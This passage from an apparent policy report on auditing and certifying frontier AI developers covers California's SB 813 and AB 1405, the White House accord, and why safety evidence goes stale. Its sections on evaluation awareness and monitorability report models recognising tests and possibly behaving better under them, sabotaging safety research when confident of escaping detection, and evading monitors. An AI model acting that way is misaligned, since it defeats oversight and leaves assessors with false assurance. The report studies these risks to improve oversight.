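A certifier could reduce the uncertainty by requiring a written list of what employees may tell assessors. Before a company dismissed someone over contact with an assessor, an outside reviewer with access to the evidence could check whether the stated reason was genuine. The company could still dismiss an employee who gave secrets to a competitor.

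### What the law requires

According to NPR, no law in force in autumn 2026 required frontier developers to undergo third-party evaluations, although the European Union's AI Act encourages them. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. California has so far regulated the auditors but has not required anyone to hire them.

#### California's two laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed both laws on 9 September. Under the enacted text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency will designate some auditors as independent verification organisations. Applicants must describe the tests and methods they plan to use. The agency will consider whether they have enough technical expertise, manage conflicts of interest and are free from control by the companies they assess. Designated organisations may charge those companies market rates, but the fee may not depend on the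 result.

AB 1405 covers a wider group. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may offer or conduct a "covered AI audit", which examines the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026), auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work or have an interest likely to impair their objectivity. They also may not assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, was responsible at the client for what is being audited. They must state the audit's limitations in their reports and keep the reports and supporting records for at least ten years.

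The definition of a covered audit leaves a gap. An auditor who checks whether a company follows a legally required safety framework would probably have to register, but a laboratory that tests whether a model can evade its monitors might not, unless a state law required those monitors.

Newsom brought parts of the timetable forward with an executive order on 18 September. The agency must now publish its criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027, eight months before SB 813's deadline. The date for opening the auditor registry is less clear, because Mondaq gives both 1 May and 1 December 2027.

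The legislature weakened SB 813 considerably. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, an earlier version would have created a commission to write two sets of standards, one for minimum legal compliance and one for advanced safety. Amendments on 24 August removed the commission and the standards, so the agency will designate assessors without telling them how much risk is acceptable. It must also state on its website that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system. BSA, which represents software companies, welcomed the removals but still thought it was too early for California to have a separate framework for verification organisations.

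#### The experts' report

*AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, the report from the expert group that Newsom convened, came out on its due date, 16 November, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (2026). The Government Operations Agency wrote it after consulting the state's emergency services office and four experts. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) names the experts as Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich.

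The mandatory standards and independent testing that Newsom recommended on 18 November come from this report. The state would license verification organisations to do the testing, and they would give regulators their unredacted findings. The state could revoke the licence of any organisation that lost its independence or technical expertise, and would consider assigning assessors itself. Companies would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, down from 15 days. The report also recommends extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, which might help people like OpenAI's dismissed researchers.

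Officials could order a company to shut down a model at once if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. The order would apply while a court reviewed it, and officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the danger.

The report proposes funding a public computing service through a surcharge on the fees that companies pay auditors. Unless the law fixed how much auditing companies must buy, the surcharge would give them a reason to buy less, which could work against the report's other recommendations.

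#### The White House accord

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord on 29 September. They agreed to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions, and to work with an outside auditor or evaluator on their safety practices. The accord is voluntary, and the companies choose their own assessors.

| | SB 813 | AB 1405 | White House accord | California's recommendations |
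|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Auditors seeking official designation | Anyone offering or conducting a covered audit | The six signatories | Large frontier developers and their assessors |
| What assessors examine | Risks from an AI system or model | Controls needed to comply with state law | Safety practices | Compliance with state standards |
| How often | No audit required, but designated auditors report on themselves each year | No audit required | No legal schedule | Continually |
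| Who qualifies | Auditors with proven expertise and independence | Registered auditors who meet the independence rules | An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Organisations with a state licence |
| What follows from failure | The auditor can lose its designation | The auditor can lose its registration and face referral to the attorney general | No legal penalty | An assessor can lose its licence, and a company can face an emergency shutdown order |

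None of these amounts to continuous certification. California's two laws penalise bad auditors, but a developer that fails an audit may carry on. The recommendations come closest because assessment would be mandatory and would continue as models changed. But they are not binding, and legislators could not introduce bills to enact them until 7 December. As the governor's office summarises them, they also include no agreed level of risk and no certificate that lapses when its conditions are no longer met. The shutdown power is for imminent danger, so a monitor that had stopped working might not be enough to trigger it.

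### False comfort and legal protection

Some critics worry that poor assessments could be worse than none. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public. It gives the example of a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the centre told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy the law.

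How much a certificate should reassure readers depends on how often unsafe programmes pass. Suppose half of 100 programmes are unsafe, and an assessor passes all 50 safe ones but catches only half of the unsafe ones. Of the 75 that pass, 25 are unsafe. A certificate then lowers the chance that a programme is unsafe from one in two to one in three, which is useful but doesn't justify treating a certified programme as safe. If the company has found an assessor who passes every programme, the certificate provides no information, because the chance stays at one in two.

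A weak certificate can increase risk if people relax other safeguards because of it. In the example, a government might let certified companies run agents with twice as much access to outside systems. If this doubled the harm an unsafe programme could do, the expected harm from each certified programme would rise by a third, even though the assessor had rejected 25 unsafe ones.

#### Certificates as a legal shield

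Certification could weaken other safeguards, for example by giving developers legal protection. The first version of SB 813 to deal with AI would have made certification a defence against claims for injury or property damage. Under a later version, courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person could show otherwise. Injured people would struggle to show this because the developer would hold most of the evidence.

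A complete defence could also discourage repairs. Suppose a certified company discovers a flaw with a 1% chance of causing $1 billion in damage, and a $2 million repair would halve that chance. The repair is worth making if the company is liable for the damage, because it saves the company an expected $5 million, but it saves nothing if the certificate protects the company from paying.

There is a case for giving audited companies some legal protection, because audits in California are voluntary and companies may avoid them if the findings can only hurt them in court. A company that hired a demanding assessor and fixed the problems the assessor found has also taken more care than one that did neither. Under the enacted law, an audit carried out to one of the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that an AI system caused harm. The audit isn't a full defence, but a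 court can consider how thorough it was and what the company did about the results.

#### Why imperfect scrutiny can still help

The alternative to outside scrutiny, however imperfect, is usually the company's own assessment. Bauer-Kahan argued for the new laws on the grounds that the public cannot expect the industry to "grade its own homework" (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) makes the more cautious case that outside assessors can reduce conflicts of interest and bring a wider range of expertise, but that nobody yet has reliable ways to measure much of what they want to know about AI systems.

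Two cases from 2026 suggest that outside scrutiny is useful even under poor conditions. A short pilot by METR and Redwood Research revealed gaps in OpenAI's monitoring coverage, and METR criticised Anthropic's risk report while depending on the company for access. Neither organisation was as independent as a certifier should be, but both gave the public information that the companies' own accounts had left out.

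The 737 MAX shows the risk of a different arrangement, in which Boeing did much of the checking and the FAA certified the result. Airlines and passengers had reason to think that the FAA had examined the plane's riskiest features itself. An AI assessment that lists what its assessors did not check is less likely to mislead people in this way, even if it is much less thorough. Until assessors have secure funding and legal rights of access, they can publish such limited findings without certifying a whole programme as safe enough.

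## Why safety evidence loses value over time

Even an honest and independent assessment describes a company as it was when the assessors gathered their evidence. The company then trains more capable models, which may exceed what the tests can measure, detect when they are being tested, or reveal less to monitors. Its staff may also follow rules less carefully than they did during the assessment. These changes can weaken the evidence while the certificate still looks valid.

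### When capabilities outgrow the tests

A test measures ability well only while models fail part of it. Once a model passes nearly every task, the test is saturated, and the score cannot show how far the model's ability exceeds the level needed to pass. A saturated test still gives a lower limit on what the model can do, but a company needs an upper limit to argue that its model is too weak to cause a catastrophe.

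METR ran into this problem when measuring time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a stated reliability, usually 50%, where length is the time a human expert would need. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then fits a curve showing how each model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. Locating that point requires enough tasks that the model fails.

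In January 2026 METR enlarged its task set from 170 tasks to 228, including 31 that take an expert at least eight hours, up from 14. On 8 May, just over three months later, it added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes its results, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

Estimates below that limit are also imprecise. Before enlarging its task set, METR (2026) estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In March, METR estimated that correcting errors in the human completion times could lower the figures for leading models by about 30%, but it could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

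A company that runs out of hard tests may have to rely on weaker evidence. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy had saturated by its February risk report, so the company's judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR also thought Anthropic's argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before it could do all the research itself.

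Evaluators can keep writing harder tests and keep them private so that developers cannot train models on the answers. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, updated one of its tests in September and added another with a private set of tasks. METR's experience suggests that new tasks help, but not for long. Stanford University's AI research institute found that models now score near the maximum within months on tests meant to be challenging for years (Stanford HAI, 2026).

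Long tasks also take a lot of expert time to prepare. Suppose METR wanted 30 new tasks of 40 hours each and paid three experts to attempt every one. The attempts would take 3,600 hours, or nearly two years of one person's working time. Evaluators therefore have to start writing tests well before they are needed. They need new tests even if they keep the old ones private, because a capable enough model can pass a test it has never seen.

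### When models recognise tests

Models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and their test results may then not reflect how they behave in ordinary use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) tested whether 12 models could tell records of tests from records of real use. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute counted how often models working as research assistants in simulated settings suggested, without being asked, that they might be in a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports Anthropic's search inside its models for signs that they recognised tests. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites an earlier study of whether recognising a test changes how models comply with requests.

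| What researchers measured | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Telling tests from real use when asked | Scores from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect | Li and colleagues |
| Mentioning a possible test unprompted | Claude Opus 4.5 (pre-release version): 12.7% of cases without written reasoning, 17.1% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5: 26.5% and 36.3% | Souly and colleagues |
| Internal signs of recognising a test | About 26% of problems in one coding test and 16% in a test of destructive coding, but under 1% of real conversations | *The Evaluation Differential* |
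| A difference in compliance of more than 1% | 5 of 25 models | *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* |

The scores in the top row are best read as an upper limit, because a model that can identify a test when asked may not do so unprompted. But each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones.

Models that recognise a test do not always change their behaviour. At the AI Security Institute, models often mentioned that they might be in a test, then carried on as if the work were real. But awareness of a test can make a model look safer than it is. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported that covert harmful behaviour became more common when researchers suppressed a model's awareness of being tested and less common when they strengthened it.

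Counting how often models say they suspect a test may miss much of the problem. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's warning that this model said so less than its predecessor, but could often tell tests from real use without saying so. The trend can also reverse, since Anthropic reported in June that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced such suspicions significantly more than earlier models.

#### What a clean result shows

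Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage of safety research by any of the four models they tested. They call this some evidence against a tendency to sabotage, but warn that a model might sabotage research only when highly confident that it would escape detection.

Good test results can be weaker evidence of safety if the model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose assessors run 300 tests and the model behaves well in all of them. By the rule for clean records, its rate of misconduct in similar real work is probably below 1%. If the model recognised 30% of the tests and would have behaved well in those regardless, only the other 210 provide evidence, and the upper limit rises to 1.4%. If it recognised 99%, only three tests provide evidence, and the limit rises to 63%.

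The situation may be worse than this, because models recognise some tests more easily than others. Souly and colleagues rebuilt the tools and instructions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, to make their simulations more realistic. On ordinary tasks, models could barely tell the simulation from real sessions, and the best was right only 62% of the time. But all the models that made the comparison still found the sabotage scenarios more test-like than real work, partly because the stakes were unusually high. The added realism therefore worked for everyday tasks but only partly for the dangerous situations that matter most to a certifier.

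A certifier could instead give a model the same task twice, once made to look like a test and once like ordinary use, and measure any difference in behaviour. *The Evaluation Differential* proposes limiting safety claims where such a difference appears. In a May 2026 paper, Apollo Research called for assessors to have deeper access, including to models' internals, so that they do not have to rely only on how a model behaves in tests.

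Researchers disagree about how serious the problem already is. NPR reported that Alex Mallen of Redwood Research saw fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks in pursuit of very long-term goals. It also reported that Dan Selsam of OpenAI wrote that developers are losing the ability to evaluate how models act when they believe nobody is watching. Both could be right, since even if there is good evidence about today's models, it may be impossible to get equally good evidence about their successors.

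### When a model becomes harder to monitor

Monitorability is how reliably an overseer can detect mistakes or unsafe conduct from a model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, although the company considers Astra better aligned.

A safety case can be undermined if a new model is harder to monitor, even if the monitor has not changed. In the earlier claim tree, about 2% of escapes went unchecked. If the same monitor missed 10% of the new model's escapes, rather than 1%, the share that went unchecked would rise to about 11%. The company's figures for coverage and response times could stay the same.

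The certifier should treat a monitor's catch rate as applying only to the model it was tested on, and require new trials for each pairing of monitor and model. In *Evaluation Awareness*, O'Brien recommends that policymakers ensure models' reasoning stays readable by humans. That would protect a valuable source of evidence, but readable reasoning can still leave things out. Network records and limits on access do not depend on what a model writes, so they would lose less value when its reasoning became less informative.

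### How exceptions become normal

Safety evidence can also go out of date because people change how they work. Someone makes an exception to a rule and nothing bad happens, which makes the next exception easier to justify. Eventually staff treat the exception as usual practice.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board described this process in its August 2003 report on the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*. The shuttle broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing seven astronauts, because a piece of insulating foam had struck its left wing during launch. NASA's original design rules did not allow the fuel tank to shed debris that could hit the shuttle, but foam had come off on more than 80% of the missions for which investigators had pictures. The board found that managers had come to treat foam damage as a maintenance matter because earlier shuttles had returned safely.

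In October 2002, foam from a space shuttle's fuel tank hit one of its rocket boosters. Managers did not classify the event as seriously as they had earlier losses of foam from the same part of the tank. Two more shuttles, the second of them *Columbia*, took off before the engineers' explanation was due.

The shuttle's safe landings were weaker evidence than they seemed. About 110 flights without a fatal foam strike would rule out only a risk above roughly 3% per flight, and the size of the foam and where it hit varied from strike to strike.

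An AI company could drift in the same way. Suppose it lets one urgent training run start before its monitor is ready, and the run causes no trouble. A year later, a fifth of its runs start unmonitored and staff describe the monitoring rule as a goal, though no single decision looked like a material change. Nobody appears to have measured this kind of drift well at a frontier AI company. The gaps that METR and Redwood Research found in OpenAI's monitoring coverage may reflect drift, but they could also have come from technical faults or poor counting.

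The board recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority, with no responsibility for cost or schedule, to approve every exception to a safety requirement. NASA did so. When a large piece of foam came off during the next flight, in 2005, the agency did not launch another shuttle for almost a year, which suggests that it had become less tolerant of exceptions. All 22 flights after the accident returned safely, but 22 flights are too few to show how much the risk fell.

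For an AI programme, the certifier could approve exceptions or appoint someone to approve them. Each exception would expire on a fixed date, and the certifier would compare the combined exceptions with the original rule rather than with last year's practice.

### The arithmetic of delay

How quickly evidence goes out of date depends partly on how fast models improve. If time horizons double every d months, then over t months they grow by a factor of 2^(t/d). METR's long-run trend puts d at six or seven months, but its January 2026 figures give 89 days for the period since 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives about four months.

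| Doubling time | Growth in 3 months | Growth in 6 months | Growth in 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.3-fold | 1.8-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 4 months | 1.7-fold | 2.8-fold | 8-fold |
| 89 days | 2-fold | 4.1-fold | 17-fold |

If horizons double every four months, they grow eightfold between annual reviews and about 1.7-fold between quarterly ones. The evidence is also older than the certificate. If assessors run their tests two months before the certifier issues a one-year certificate, the tests will be 14 months old when it expires, and horizons will have grown about elevenfold since the tests were run.

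How much a model's risk rises with its time horizon depends on how long the attack takes, and the rise need not be proportional. Suppose a model's odds of success halve whenever a task becomes twice as long. If its horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, grows from 4 hours to 32, its chance of completing an attack that would take an expert 32 hours rises from 11% to 50%. For an attack that would take an expert one hour, the chance rises from 80% to 97%.

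Whether a model's capabilities lead to harm also depends on how the model tends to behave, what it can access and how well the safeguards work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear measures of success, whereas a real attacker may have to deal with incomplete information or people who respond to the attack. Time horizons, which measure the length of tasks a model can complete, also vary greatly by subject. METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software and research tasks.

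A 50% success rate also doesn't show what a model can do reliably. If every step of a harmful plan must work, a model may remain unable to carry it out long after its 50% horizon exceeds the plan's length. But an attacker who can try repeatedly may need only one success. METR estimates that measuring horizons at 99% reliability would take about 300 highly varied tasks for each range of task lengths, with almost no errors in the tasks.

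Given these differences, a certifier should use the growth figures to decide when to reassess the risk, but they are a poor basis for estimating how much it has increased.

### Faster change when AI does the research

AI systems that help build their successors could make safety assessments go out of date sooner. They might speed up the production of new models and also change the monitors, sandboxes and training methods that the assessors examined. Chan (2026), who proposes ways to measure this kind of automation, warns that AI systems could make errors in research more frequent while reducing the number of people who oversee it.

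Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on AI's role in AI development. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means that Claude completed most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work, but did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any time.

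Anthropic has not yet found a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. In its July assessment of Claude Opus 5, it concluded that the model was not close to replacing the company's research scientists and engineers.

Part of the explanation may be that the remaining human work limits the overall speed. Suppose the tasks that Claude leads had taken 26% of the company's research time, and Claude made them ten times faster. If nothing else changed, research as a whole would go only 1.3 times faster. Even if those tasks took no time, it would go only about 1.35 times faster. Claude's help with other work adds to the speedup, but staff still have to check results and wait for experiments to run.

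If progress doubled in speed, a four-month doubling time would become two months. Horizons would then grow 64-fold between annual reviews instead of eightfold. To keep growth between reviews at 1.7-fold, the certifier would have to conduct reviews about every six and a half weeks instead of quarterly.

Such a change may be hard to predict. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, concludes that existing evidence is not enough to measure or forecast automated AI research. A certifier should therefore track the pace of research directly and shorten its review intervals as soon as the pace increases, because waiting for the next annual review could use up most of the warning time.

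### Expiry dates and safety margins

Safety evidence can lose value at different rates, so the certifier could give each piece its own expiry date, rather than one date for the whole certificate, and list the changes that would invalidate it sooner. For example, results from a shutdown drill might stay useful for three months, while a monitor's catch rate could lose its value on the day the company adopts a new model.

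Assessors have already tried limiting their reviews by model capability. METR's review of Anthropic's February report applies only to Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. This limit prevented readers from applying the review to the more capable Claude Mythos Preview, but it also left that model uncovered by the review from the start. An expiry rule can stop people from relying on old evidence, but someone still has to produce new evidence.

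Evidence can also lose value when other evidence it relies on weakens. In July, Anthropic rated the alignment risk from Claude Opus 5 as very low, partly because it had given the same rating to the more capable Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 showed no new worrying signs. In its September assessment of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic cited increased uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. A certifier that withdraws or weakens a conclusion about one model should reopen every later conclusion that depends on it.

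Forecasts can cover some of the time between reviews. Suppose the certifier requires stronger sandboxes before a model's horizon reaches 32 hours. With quarterly reviews and a four-month doubling time, the company would need them once the measured horizon reached 19 hours, because it could reach 32 by the next review. If the true horizon might be twice the measured one, the company would need them at 9.5 hours. With annual reviews and the same allowance for measurement error, it would need them at 2 hours.

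The margin has a practical benefit here, because METR's tasks can still measure 9.5 hours but cannot reliably measure 19. Its weakness is that it depends on the forecast. A certifier who relied on the seven-month trend would allow for 3.3-fold growth in a year, less than half the growth a four-month trend would produce. Longer forecasts are even more fragile. METR notes that changing one assumption about future acceleration in a prominent model of AI progress moves the predicted arrival of the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

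Forecasts of how a model will behave may need a different margin. OpenAI's forecast of calculator hacking was wrong by a factor of about 21, so a twofold margin would have been far too small. The record so far supports using forecasts to schedule the next test earlier, but not to skip a test.

### AI systems as assessors

If AI speeds up development, assessors may need AI to keep up. The Hugging Face investigators already relied on AI agents to read most of their records. At Anthropic, according to Raj, automated monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of those reach a human. Neither company staff nor outside assessors could read all the flagged transcripts.

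An AI assessor may miss the same things as the model it assesses, especially if both learned from similar data. Souly and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to run their simulations, including those that tested Sonnet 4.5 itself. If the tested model seemed suspicious of the simulation, the assessor could go back and try a different approach. The researchers acknowledge that this may sometimes have led to a conversation in which the model was still suspicious but the assessor failed to notice, although they expect the effect to be minor.

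An AI grader also checked for sabotage. It flagged a few cases, and every one that people reviewed was a false alarm. The review was useful, but it covered only flagged cases, so it could not reveal sabotage that the grader missed.

Using a model from another company as the assessor may not avoid shared blind spots. In one *EvalDetectBench* experiment, six models from three companies judged records of one another's real work. They showed little sign of treating their own company's models differently, but all six rated the records from Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, mainly because of how that model writes. The experiment was about recognising tests rather than misconduct, but it shows that models from different companies can share a bias.

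The overlap between assessors' mistakes matters more than the number of assessors. If two AI readers each miss 10% of serious cases and their mistakes are independent, 1% of serious cases will get past both. If the second reader also misses half of the cases the first one misses, 5% will get past both, and a third similar reader may catch few of those.

A certifier can measure how often AI readers miss the same misconduct by showing each one the same planted cases and counting those they all miss. Having people reread a random sample would be less conclusive at Anthropic's scale. If they reread 300 of a week's flagged transcripts and found nothing serious, the full set could still contain up to about 1,000 serious cases. The certifier would therefore need larger samples, or evidence that does not depend on AI readers, before relying on those readers to keep a certificate current.
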